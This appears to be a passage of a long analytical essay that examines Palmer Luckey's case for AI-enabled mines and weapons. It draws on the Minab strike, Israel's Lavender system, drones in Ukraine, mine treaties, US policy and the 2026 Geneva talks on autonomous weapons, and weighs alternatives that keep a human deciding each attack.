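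No one has identified the person who approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision in this case. If so, human control did not protect the school, perhaps because that person relied on the same outdated record used by the machine.

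Recognition software in the missile would probably not have helped either. It would have had to detect the playground or the children in the last seconds of flight and then override the target list. Software that checks the list beforehand is more promising. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to review. This is a good argument for using AI in planning, where there is time to investigate a discrepancy, but it does little to support Luckey's argument for putting intelligence in the weapon.

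Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Post that anybody who thinks AI will "magically solve the fog and friction of war is lying to you". He said the biggest challenge was feeding the model current and accurate data.

### Target selection in Gaza

Israel has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza since the war began in October 2023. Its military has described a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to analysts and lets them produce targets faster. A second system, Lavender, is more disputed.

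In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

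The officers also said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It often bombed these men at home, they said, and used unguided bombs to save the expensive ones. By this account, an army can use AI to choose its targets and still hit them with imprecise weapons and accept heavy collateral damage.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

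Nobody outside the military can check the 10 percent and 20-second figures, and the six officers remain anonymous. But if they correctly reported how many civilian deaths the army permitted per strike, people chose that number, and making Lavender more accurate would not have changed it. Bales and Mutschler similarly list AI-assisted target generation alongside high thresholds for collateral damage and attacks on militants' homes, but they don't try to measure how much harm each did.

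### Drones in Ukraine

Many AI-guided drones in Ukraine do a narrower job than Luckey's imagined mine. A pilot finds and selects the target, and software then keeps the drone on course for the last stretch, even if jamming breaks the radio link. This reduces misses, but it doesn't stop the drone from hitting the wrong car if the pilot selected it by mistake.

Small drones have harmed many civilians, but little of that harm can be traced to AI. UN human rights monitors attributed nearly 400 civilian deaths and more than 2,600 injuries in Ukraine to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Those figures do not separate AI-guided drones from others. Pilots flew most of these drones by camera and could see many of the civilians they killed. Some used that view to target civilians. A UN commission concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with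 such drones in the Kherson region.

Nobody can say whether drones that choose their own targets are more or less dangerous to civilians than piloted ones, because it is not known how many civilians they have killed or how many attacks they have made. The three people killed at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to an AI-controlled drone. There may have been others, since it is rarely possible to tell from wreckage whether a pilot or a program made the final decision.

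A Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each crash attracts attention. He expects the public to judge deaths caused by automation more harshly than others, even if autonomous weapons prove safer overall. He may be right about the public, but researchers can test the safety of cars by comparing crashes per mile, while no army publishes equivalent data for weapons. He also acknowledges that automation could increase the number of strikes and "make deadly errors at scale".

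### Data that would settle the matter

To find out whether precise weapons spare civilians, researchers would need a record of every strike, including those that killed nobody. Each record would have to include the type of weapon, the intended target, the number of people nearby, the time available for checks and the rule used to approve the attack. Independent investigators would have to count the dead. Researchers could then compare similar strikes instead of whole wars.

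Researchers would also need to measure how a new weapon affects the number of strikes. Armies usually equip units one after another, so researchers could compare areas where units had received the weapon with areas where units were still waiting for it, before and after delivery. If civilian deaths fell per strike but rose in total by more than in the other areas, the army was probably using the weapon more freely. Commanders tend to send new equipment to the hardest fighting first, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

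Luckey's mine would be much easier to test, because a manufacturer could leave the sensors and software beside ordinary roads for months, without any explosive, and measure the false alarm rate without a war.

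## What does the law demand of mines and autonomous weapons?

The law of war puts duties on the people who lay a mine and doesn't require the mine itself to recognize its target. They must aim it at something military, and they may not lay it if they expect excessive harm to civilians. An army can therefore lawfully lay an ordinary anti-vehicle mine on a road it has closed to civilians, but can break the law by laying a much smarter one on a road full of buses. No treaty bans anti-vehicle mines or autonomous weapons as a class. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

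### Laying a mine on a road

The basic rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Under the rule of distinction, an army may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A stretch of road can be a military objective if enemy tanks are likely to use it and blocking it would bring a definite advantage. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not aimed at a specific military objective, or if the weapon cannot be aimed at one.

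The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack even on a real military objective if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule gives no formula for weighing the two. The attacker must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warning civilians when circumstances permit.

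A commander who orders an air strike makes these judgments minutes or hours before the explosion, but one who orders a minefield has to make them for the whole time the mines will be armed, without knowing what will drive past.

Suppose an army expects a column of tanks on a country road. It evacuates the villages, blocks the road to civilians and records where it puts the mines. Ordinary pressure mines would normally be lawful there because no civilian vehicles should be on the road, even though either a bus or a tank could set them off.

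Now suppose the same road is the only way out of a crowded town, the tanks may never arrive, and the army gives no warning. Its officers know that the first heavy vehicle to cross a mine will probably be civilian. They would fail to take precautions, and the expected harm would very likely be excessive. If they mined the road with no particular target in mind, only because somebody might use it, the attack would also be indiscriminate.

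Better target recognition could change the answer in the cases between these two. If tests showed that a mine mistook only one civilian vehicle in 100,000 for a tank, a commander could expect much less civilian harm on a road with some traffic, and an attack that would otherwise be disproportionate might become lawful. Under Amended Protocol II, the main international agreement on mine use, armies must also consider "the availability and feasibility of using alternatives" when they decide on precautions. An army that owned a mine that could reliably recognize its targets but laid a crude one on a bus route would have trouble defending the choice. This part of the law helps Luckey's argument most, but that help depends on a tested error rate, and the alternatives an army must consider also include closing the road.

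#### Anti-tank mines near Shiraz

The United States appears to have used anti-vehicle mines in a populated area during the war with Iran. This would be the first American use of land mines in more than two decades. Photographs posted on 26 March 2026 show what four munitions experts identified as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines in a residential area near the southern city of Shiraz, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post story. Aircraft release these mines from a dispenser system called Gator.

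Iranian state media described explosive packages slightly larger than tuna cans and said that some had exploded after people handled them and that several people had died. CBS News said it could not verify the images itself and attributed the identification to the research group Bellingcat.

If the Iranian account is right, these people died after picking up a mine meant for tanks, which is not how the deaths Luckey describes happen. Software that could recognize a school bus would have protected them only if it also kept the mine from exploding in someone's hands.

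The legality of the attack depends on what the mines were meant to stop, how long they stayed armed and whether anybody warned the residents. In its April *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked when and where the mines were used, what types they were, and what American forces had done to keep them out of populated areas. It also asked whether the dispensers held anti-personnel mines, since Gator can carry these as well as anti-tank mines. If the aim was to block a road that Iranian missile launchers were using, the attack may have had a lawful objective, but scattering mines among houses would still be hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions to protect civilians.

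### What the two mine treaties ban

Two treaties deal specifically with mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty completely bans one kind of mine, while the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulates every kind.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Amended Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Allows detectable ones that disable themselves; hand-laid ones without a timer must be in a fenced, marked and guarded area |
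| Anti-vehicle mines | Does not cover them | Allows them; scattered ones need a timer "to the extent feasible" |
| Clearance | Within ten years of joining, with possible extensions | Without delay after active hostilities end |
| China, Russia and the United States | None has joined | All three have joined |

The 1997 ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines, for political and military reasons. The campaign for the treaty focused on people maimed by mines in fields and on footpaths, and most of the evidence it gathered concerned anti-personnel mines. Many armies were willing to give those up but regarded anti-vehicle mines as essential against tanks. A wider ban would probably have lost the support of some of their governments.

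Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off. Campaigners feared that governments would use the word "primarily" to keep mines with two purposes, and the Mine Ban Treaty omits it. But the treaty exempts anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tries to move the mine. Governments have disagreed ever since about anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident.

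CCW members later discussed a separate protocol on anti-vehicle mines, but the effort failed in 2006. The United States and about two dozen other countries issued a voluntary declaration instead. International law therefore allows hand-laid anti-vehicle mines that have no timer and are made of plastic that metal detectors miss. The general rules still apply to where and how an army uses them.

Amended Protocol II allows for some failures in the timers it requires. Up to 10 percent of scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. In a field of 1,000 mines that barely met this standard, 100 could remain after 30 days, although most of those should stop working over the next three months.

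### Why Russia's neighbors left

Five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty since December 2025. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals that month, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. All five border Russia, although Lithuania and Poland border only the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. They gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the last country should have left by 20 February 2026. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, so it would now have 161 if no other country has joined or left.

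The five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia never joined the treaty, so its army can use anti-personnel mines while a member defending against it cannot. The five are mostly small countries facing a much larger army, and mines can slow an attack until allies arrive. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged these security concerns. Others argued that the harm from the mines outweighs any military use. The meeting's final report expressed "regret" about the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered that wording too weak. The treaty's special envoy, Prince Mired of Jordan, warned that it could lose its "teeth".

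In July 2025, Ukraine instead told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no procedure for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war is over.

This has little effect on the mine in Luckey's example, because members of the Mine Ban Treaty could always lay anti-vehicle mines. The five countries have regained the right to use mines that a child can set off on foot, and civilians already account for most recorded mine casualties. Amended Protocol II still binds all five.

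### American land mine policy

Almost every recent US president has changed the country's rules on anti-personnel mines. Bill Clinton called for a treaty in the 1990s but did not join the one that resulted, arguing that American forces needed mines in Korea. Obama later limited their use to the Korean peninsula. In January 2020, Trump allowed the use of mines with timers anywhere in the world (*Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Non-persistent Landmines*, 2020). Biden brought back the Korea-only rule in 2022, then made an exception in late 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

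Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the policy again on 2 December 2025. In a memo from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he called mines a "force multiplier" that helps troops hold off a larger enemy. He ordered a review to recommend a new policy by 2 March 2026 and issued interim rules that apply until he signs that policy. It is unclear whether he has signed it.

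The interim rules set no geographic limits. The senior officers who run American operations in each region can approve mines themselves in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell Hegseth afterwards. Every armed mine, whether laid by hand or scattered, must be built to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. For anti-vehicle mines, this is stricter than Amended Protocol II. The interim rules also repeat the protocol's duties to warn civilians where possible, record minefields and deal with the mines after the fighting ends.

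Hegseth says reliable automatic shutoff "appropriately" reduces the risk that mines pose to civilians. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL, which opposes the policy, says experts warn that self-destruct mechanisms often fail. Even with a perfect timer, a mine armed for 30 days would have about a 70 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle if, as in the earlier made-up example, 20 such vehicles passed each day and the mine mistook one in 500 for a target.

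The interim rules don't require a mine to recognize what it attacks. But Hegseth tells the military services to explore mines and alternatives "that could further reduce" the risk to civilians, and to consider systems that soldiers can switch on and off from a distance. That gives some encouragement to a company with a mine that could avoid attacking a school bus, but it doesn't oblige the Army to buy it.

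### How the law treats autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the ordinary rules apply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's members to check, while they develop or buy a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by that article but has required its own legal reviews since the 1970s.

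For a mine with target recognition, the reviewers would have to know how often it attacks civilian vehicles, and under what conditions. The law sets no maximum error rate. It does presume that objects normally in civilian use, such as schools and houses, are civilian when there is doubt, and this would cover a school bus. Engineers would have to turn that presumption into a firing threshold, and nobody has settled whether a score of 0.9 for "tank" leaves too much doubt. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them, so a buyer and a manufacturer could both accept an error rate that the public never sees.

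#### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon also has a policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it rewrote in January 2023. It uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and for how long to release a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

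Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Developers must show in realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should also keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it should stop or prompt them for instructions.

These requirements would resolve many of the doubts about a mine that chooses between buses and tanks, but the directive's 2023 text explicitly excludes mines. The exclusion made sense when mines were simple devices with their own rules. For the weapon Luckey imagines, however, the Pentagon could skip the directive's senior review if it classified the device as a mine rather than an autonomous weapon. The right label can be uncertain, as with the XM204, which has three sensors and is officially called a "terrain-shaping munition".

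#### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). It has elsewhere described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's presence sets them off and the person who laid them doesn't know who the victim will be.

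Unlike the people Luckey usually argues against, the ICRC would accept some autonomous weapons. It wants to ban weapons that target people directly or whose effects users can't predict, and to limit all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

A mine that attacked only tanks could pass this test if it behaved predictably and was limited to a small area and a set period. It would probably also have to be away from civilians. An AI version of an anti-personnel mine would fail, even with excellent recognition, because its targets would be people. The ICRC objects to weapons that target people partly on moral grounds.

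The ICRC also disputes the claim that new weapons are more humane. It says today's most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair reason to be wary of sales claims, but it doesn't show that the technology caused the devastation or that older weapons would have caused less.

### What the Geneva conference decided

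States have discussed autonomous weapons within the CCW for more than a decade. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to work out "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

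The experts finished their work that month. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the result as an agreement by nearly 130 countries on what these weapons are and a first step toward treaty talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the same text heavily watered down. Both descriptions can be true, because a text that every government accepts is likely to be weaker than most of them wanted.

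The next step was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric had said in August that it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. An Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, adds that Britain did not sign.

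The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 members a veto. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer committed members to a treaty, only to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

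The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The members will decide afterwards whether the instrument is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

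The ambassador has a point, because the experts' earlier task was to collect elements and they now have to write a whole instrument. But the same governments can block it again in 2028, and weapons are changing much faster than the text. The CCW's members outlawed blinding lasers in 1995, the last time they banned a weapon before armies had begun to use it widely.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Canada and other governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the UN because they thought the CCW's rules on mines were too weak. Another option is the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by a majority vote. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, each time in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, and then in the full Assembly.

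| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | Normally votes in December |

The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. For the full Assembly, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) records the 2024 result, and the catalog entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the vote of 1 December 2025. The resolutions are not binding and ask for fairly little. The 2025 text called on the CCW experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A government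 can vote for that and still oppose a treaty, so the 164 votes for the resolution can't all be counted as support for a ban. During the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

### The "shadow campaign" claim

At Pepperdine in October 2024, Luckey said "many of our adversaries" were waging a shadow campaign at the UN. Gizmodo quotes him as saying its purpose was "to trick Western countries that fancy themselves morally aligned" into not using AI for weapons or defense. He didn't name the adversaries, but in the next sentence he mentioned Russian and Chinese jamming.

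Russia's public record is the opposite of what he describes. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, ten months before Luckey spoke, and against those of 2024 and 2025. In a 2024 paper for the CCW talks, which JURIST cites, it argued that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defense interests. It maintains that existing law already covers these weapons. In Geneva, it blocked the agenda on the first day and refused the word "negotiate" on the last. A government that wanted to trick the West into a ban would hardly use its veto to prevent one. (The UN's catalog entry lists Russia and China among the sponsors of the 2025 resolution, but this doesn't fit Russia's vote and is probably a clerical error.)

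China's record fits the claim better. It abstained in 2023, but in 2018 it had said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper that year described such weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Anduril's products, which Luckey says all have a kill switch, would not meet that description, and neither would most of China's own. China could therefore appear to favor a ban while giving up almost nothing. This is a reason to be suspicious of Chinese diplomacy, but such a ban would not have stopped Western countries from using AI in weapons either.

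The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, though it already preferred voluntary standards to a treaty. In 2025, it voted against, as did Russia. A year later in Geneva, the two countries worked to weaken the same text. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent. The main accounts of the conference do not list China among the countries that blocked the mandate.

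Most of the pressure for a treaty has come from elsewhere. Austria led the work on the 2023 resolution. In Geneva, it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a binding protocol, according to JURIST. Belgium belongs to NATO, and New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States. These governments have argued their case publicly for years, together with the ICRC and groups such as Human Rights Watch.

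Public votes don't rule out a secret campaign, since Russia could oppose a treaty in Geneva while quietly encouraging activists in Berlin. But Luckey offered no evidence of this in the remarks Gizmodo reports. A simpler explanation for the known facts is that many countries without advanced weapons industries want to limit weapons that others might use against them.

He could have argued better, without any plot, that Russia can stay out of a treaty made outside the CCW, and that the new rules would then bind only the countries that joined. Finland and Poland gave up anti-personnel mines under such a treaty, then decided that this was too dangerous while Russia kept its own. Western governments could face the same problem with autonomous weapons. The United States, Anduril's largest customer, could also stay out, as it did with the mine treaty in 1997.

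## Is the choice between smart weapons and dumb weapons?

Armies usually have other options. An army that wants to stop tanks on a road can limit how long its mines stay armed, have a soldier approve each explosion, or defend the road without mines. Luckey's argument answers someone who would rather lay an ordinary mine than one that recognizes buses, but few of his opponents want that. The argument is also weaker for the drones and aircraft that Anduril sells, because recognizing targets makes a mine attack fewer vehicles but can let a drone attack more.

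### The argument, premise by premise

Luckey's remark on *60 Minutes* amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A mine that cannot tell a bus from a tank kills civilians.
2. AI can tell them apart, so a mine with AI would kill fewer civilians.
3. The alternative to the AI mine is the ordinary one.
4. Choosing the more harmful of two weapons earns no moral credit.

If all four are true, refusing the AI mine earns no moral credit. It doesn't follow that accepting the mine earns any, since the better of two weapons may still be one that nobody should use.

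The premise about mines is true of common pressure mines. The premise about AI is true in good conditions, and even mediocre recognition is better than none. On the road with 1,000 civilian vehicles for every tank, a false alarm rate of 1 percent reduced the chance that a mine's one shot hits a civilian vehicle from 99.9 to 91 percent. The argument depends mostly on the premise about alternatives, because the others are no reason to criticize someone who would lay neither mine.

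Whether the choice is between smart and dumb weapons depends on who is refusing the smart ones. If an engineer declines to work on target recognition, the army may simply lay the mines it already has, and the refusal protects nobody. A defense minister can order the army to lay neither kind. A campaigner for a treaty on autonomous weapons isn't choosing between mines. Human Rights Watch, for example, campaigns against both autonomous weapons and land mines. Luckey's premise fits the engineer's situation best, but he mostly uses it against campaigners. He told CBS News that he usually teases such critics by asking whether NATO should have "squirt guns or slingshots", as if they opposed every effective weapon.

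The premise about moral credit rests on the harm weapons do, but some critics object on other grounds. Camosy (2026), in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, writes that putting human lives at the mercy of robots without human input violates the principles of our civilization. *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, from EPPC, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues from the Book of Genesis that a human must authorize deadly force.

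Luckey's example is strongest against the objection that nobody authorizes a smart weapon's individual attacks. Nobody authorizes each explosion of an ordinary mine either, so a critic who accepts ordinary mines can't consistently reject smart ones for that reason. But a critic can reject both. The EPPC article also accepts AI that identifies targets as long as a person decides whether to attack, an option Luckey's two choices leave out.

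### Other ways to stop a tank

The main options protect different people and have different costs for the army.

| Option | A bus during the fighting | People who come later | Main cost to the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anti-vehicle mine | In danger | In danger, possibly for decades | Blocks its own vehicles too |
| Self-deactivating mine | In danger until the timer runs out | Mostly safe | Needs replacing if the enemy comes late |
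| Operator-fired munition | Safe if the operator sees that it is a bus | Mostly safe | Soldiers have to keep watch |
| Mine with target recognition | Safe if the software recognizes it | In danger unless there is also a timer | Higher price, and some missed tanks |
| No mine | Safe from mines | Safe from mines | Has to stop the tanks another way |

An army can also combine recognition software with a soldier's judgment, making a mine that is neither dumb nor autonomous. Suppose the software has a false alarm rate of 1 percent but alerts a soldier instead of firing. If the soldier approves firing at every real tank and in one in ten false alarms, the effective false alarm rate is 0.1 percent. On the same road, the chance that the mine's one shot hits a civilian vehicle falls from 91 to about 50 percent. The benefit would shrink if the soldier trusted the software too much, as some officers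 reportedly did with Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

Software can also warn people about what they must not attack. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian system that identifies people and objects that soldiers may not target. It is meant to reduce the operator's workload, for example when a target vehicle is moving through a town and the danger to bystanders keeps changing. A speaker in the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) called for serious investment in real-time digital maps of civilian surroundings, so that decision-makers understand what an attack would do. A weapon system that uses such software is smart in any ordinary sense, but a person still decides whether to attack.

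Some protection for civilians doesn't depend on the weapon. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the debate focuses too much on the final moments of targeting, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026). He treats an AI weapon as one part of a system that also includes people, rules and institutions. For a mine, that system includes the officer who decides whether to close a mined road to civilians.

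Without mines, the tanks may get through and kill civilians in the next town, or the army may shell the road instead and do more harm than a minefield would have. Anyone who rejects all mines should be able to say how they would stop the tanks. One answer is to use soldiers with guided anti-tank missiles, who can look before they fire but risk being killed. An army that accepts this risk to spare civilians is making a sacrifice, and people often give moral credit for that.

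### Jamming and the shortage of operators

Luckey objects to having an operator approve each attack because an enemy can jam the link between the operator and the weapon, and because a large war will have far more weapons than operators.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Russian jamming often made Ukraine's cheap civilian drones useless, and that Ukraine was looking for autonomous systems that would be harder to stop. The philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but in *Robots and Respect* he describes strong military reasons for wanting them. Long-range drones need large amounts of satellite data, which limits how many an army can fly at once. Submarines have to stay silent to avoid detection, and air combat may come to require faster reactions than people have.

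The problem is smaller for a mine because it stays where soldiers put it, so they can connect it by cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect a cable, although shellfire can cut it. The connection also needs to carry less data, since a drone pilot needs continuous video, while a soldier deciding whether to set off a mine may need only one clear picture and a way to answer yes or no.

The army still has to decide what the mine should do if the link fails. If the mine doesn't fire, an enemy who breaks the link can drive through, as Luckey warns. If it starts firing by itself, jamming gains the enemy nothing, but no operator can stop the mine from firing on a passing bus. A commander could compromise by letting the mine fire on its own for a few hours after losing contact, on a road already closed to civilians. Jamming is a good reason for that short period of autonomy, but not for making the mine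 autonomous from the day soldiers lay it.

On some roads, time is a harder problem than jamming. A vehicle at 50 kilometers an hour takes 72 seconds to cover a kilometer, which is enough time for a soldier who can see it coming. If a bend hides the vehicle until it is 30 meters away, the soldier has about two seconds.

Luckey is right that large wars don't allow one person for each weapon, but mines spend nearly all their time waiting. Suppose one soldier watches 100 mines, 20 civilian vehicles pass each mine every day, and software alerts the soldier only to suspicious vehicles, wrongly flagging 1 percent of the civilian ones. The soldier would get about 20 false alarms a day, less than one an hour. Alerts would jump when a column of tanks arrived, but the soldier could check the column for civilian vehicles and then approve an attack on all of it. So the shortage of people is a better reason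 to have software filter the traffic than to remove the soldier.

Luckey would keep people aboard most Navy ships. He told the Hoover Institution that America needs three to five times as many ships with the same number of sailors or fewer, but he expects lightly crewed ships to be much more common than uncrewed ones. His example was an aircraft carrier with 120 people instead of 5,000, which is still enough people to decide when to fire.

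His reply is stronger for swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with each other. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the drones in Ukraine didn't really cooperate yet. He expects battles between thousands of cooperating drones over the next several decades, with people giving general directions like a coach on the sidelines. Nobody could approve each attack in such a battle, but few of those conditions apply to a row of mines on a country road.

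### Holding fire and hunting

An ordinary mine explodes under any vehicle heavy enough to set it off. If engineers add software that can only block the explosion, a driver who crosses the mine is never worse off than with the ordinary one. The software may fail to spare a bus, but the bus would have set off the ordinary mine too. This is why Luckey's example is so persuasive, but it assumes that the army lays the same number of mines in the same places for the same length of time. If trust in the software led officers to mine busier roads, the total harm could still rise, as it can with precise bombs.

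Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, for weapons in general. People choose the target, and the software can do nothing except call off the attack if it unexpectedly detects something protected, such as a Red Cross symbol, a listed hospital or school, or a sign of surrender. They prefer this to MaxAI, which would judge whether killing is ethically permissible, because MinAI needs to recognize only a short list of things. MaxAI would have to weigh conflicting rules and could introduce fatal errors of its own.

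An obvious objection is that the enemy would paint red crosses on its tanks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal, and that their software, MinAI, would respond only to protected objects that the people who chose the target had not expected. A commander who already knew the crosses were false could therefore still attack. MinAI might have helped in Minab if the missile had carried a list of schools more recent than the military's own records.

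In an autonomous drone, by contrast, recognition software makes new attacks possible. Without a pilot or this software, a drone can fly to a set of coordinates but can't search a district for vehicles. The software lets it search, and each false alarm then becomes an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

If 1,000 civilian vehicles were each about to cross a live mine, software with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would prevent about 990 explosions. The same software in a fleet of drones searching that traffic would cause about ten attacks on civilians. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but without it the mines would have attacked every vehicle and the drones would have attacked none.

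The July 2026 drone attack in Zaporizhzhia is a real example of recognition used for hunting. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drone that killed three people there had miscalculated its flight path. He argues that treating every fuel canister as a target, as the drones were trained to do, is probably a war crime in itself.

Luckey's conclusion about mines does apply to a drone that replaces a worse attack on the same target. If an army would otherwise shell a village to destroy one tank, a drone designed to hit only the tank is an improvement, even if it sometimes hits the wrong thing. But if the army uses the drone for an attack it would not otherwise have made, it has to justify the additional harm by what the attack achieves. It can't justify that harm by arguing that an ordinary mine would have been even less discriminating.

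Much of what Anduril sells searches for targets. This matters less for Roadrunner, which hunts other drones, than for a weapon like the Altius. Some mines also do more than wait for a target to touch them. The XM204 can attack vehicles up to 50 meters away, so its sensors extend its reach as well as restraining it.

### Pit traps, sea mines and Aegis

Luckey also argues that autonomous weapons are nothing new. His examples at TED included pit traps, anti-ship mines, radar-seeking missiles, the Aegis combat system on American destroyers and the guns that protect most warships from incoming missiles. He said that people who don't want to open Pandora's box are too late and are really asking to "shove it back in and close it again".

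These examples show that weapons have attacked without a person approving the target. They also weaken some philosophical objections to autonomous weapons. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, surveys three common arguments against these weapons and concludes that some of them fail to show a moral difference from more established weapons.

But a long history of use doesn't make a weapon acceptable. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which are among the simplest autonomous weapons. Luckey's own argument has the same difficulty, because in a single answer at TED he cited anti-ship mines to show that autonomy is normal and then land mines to show how bad a weapon without intelligence can be.

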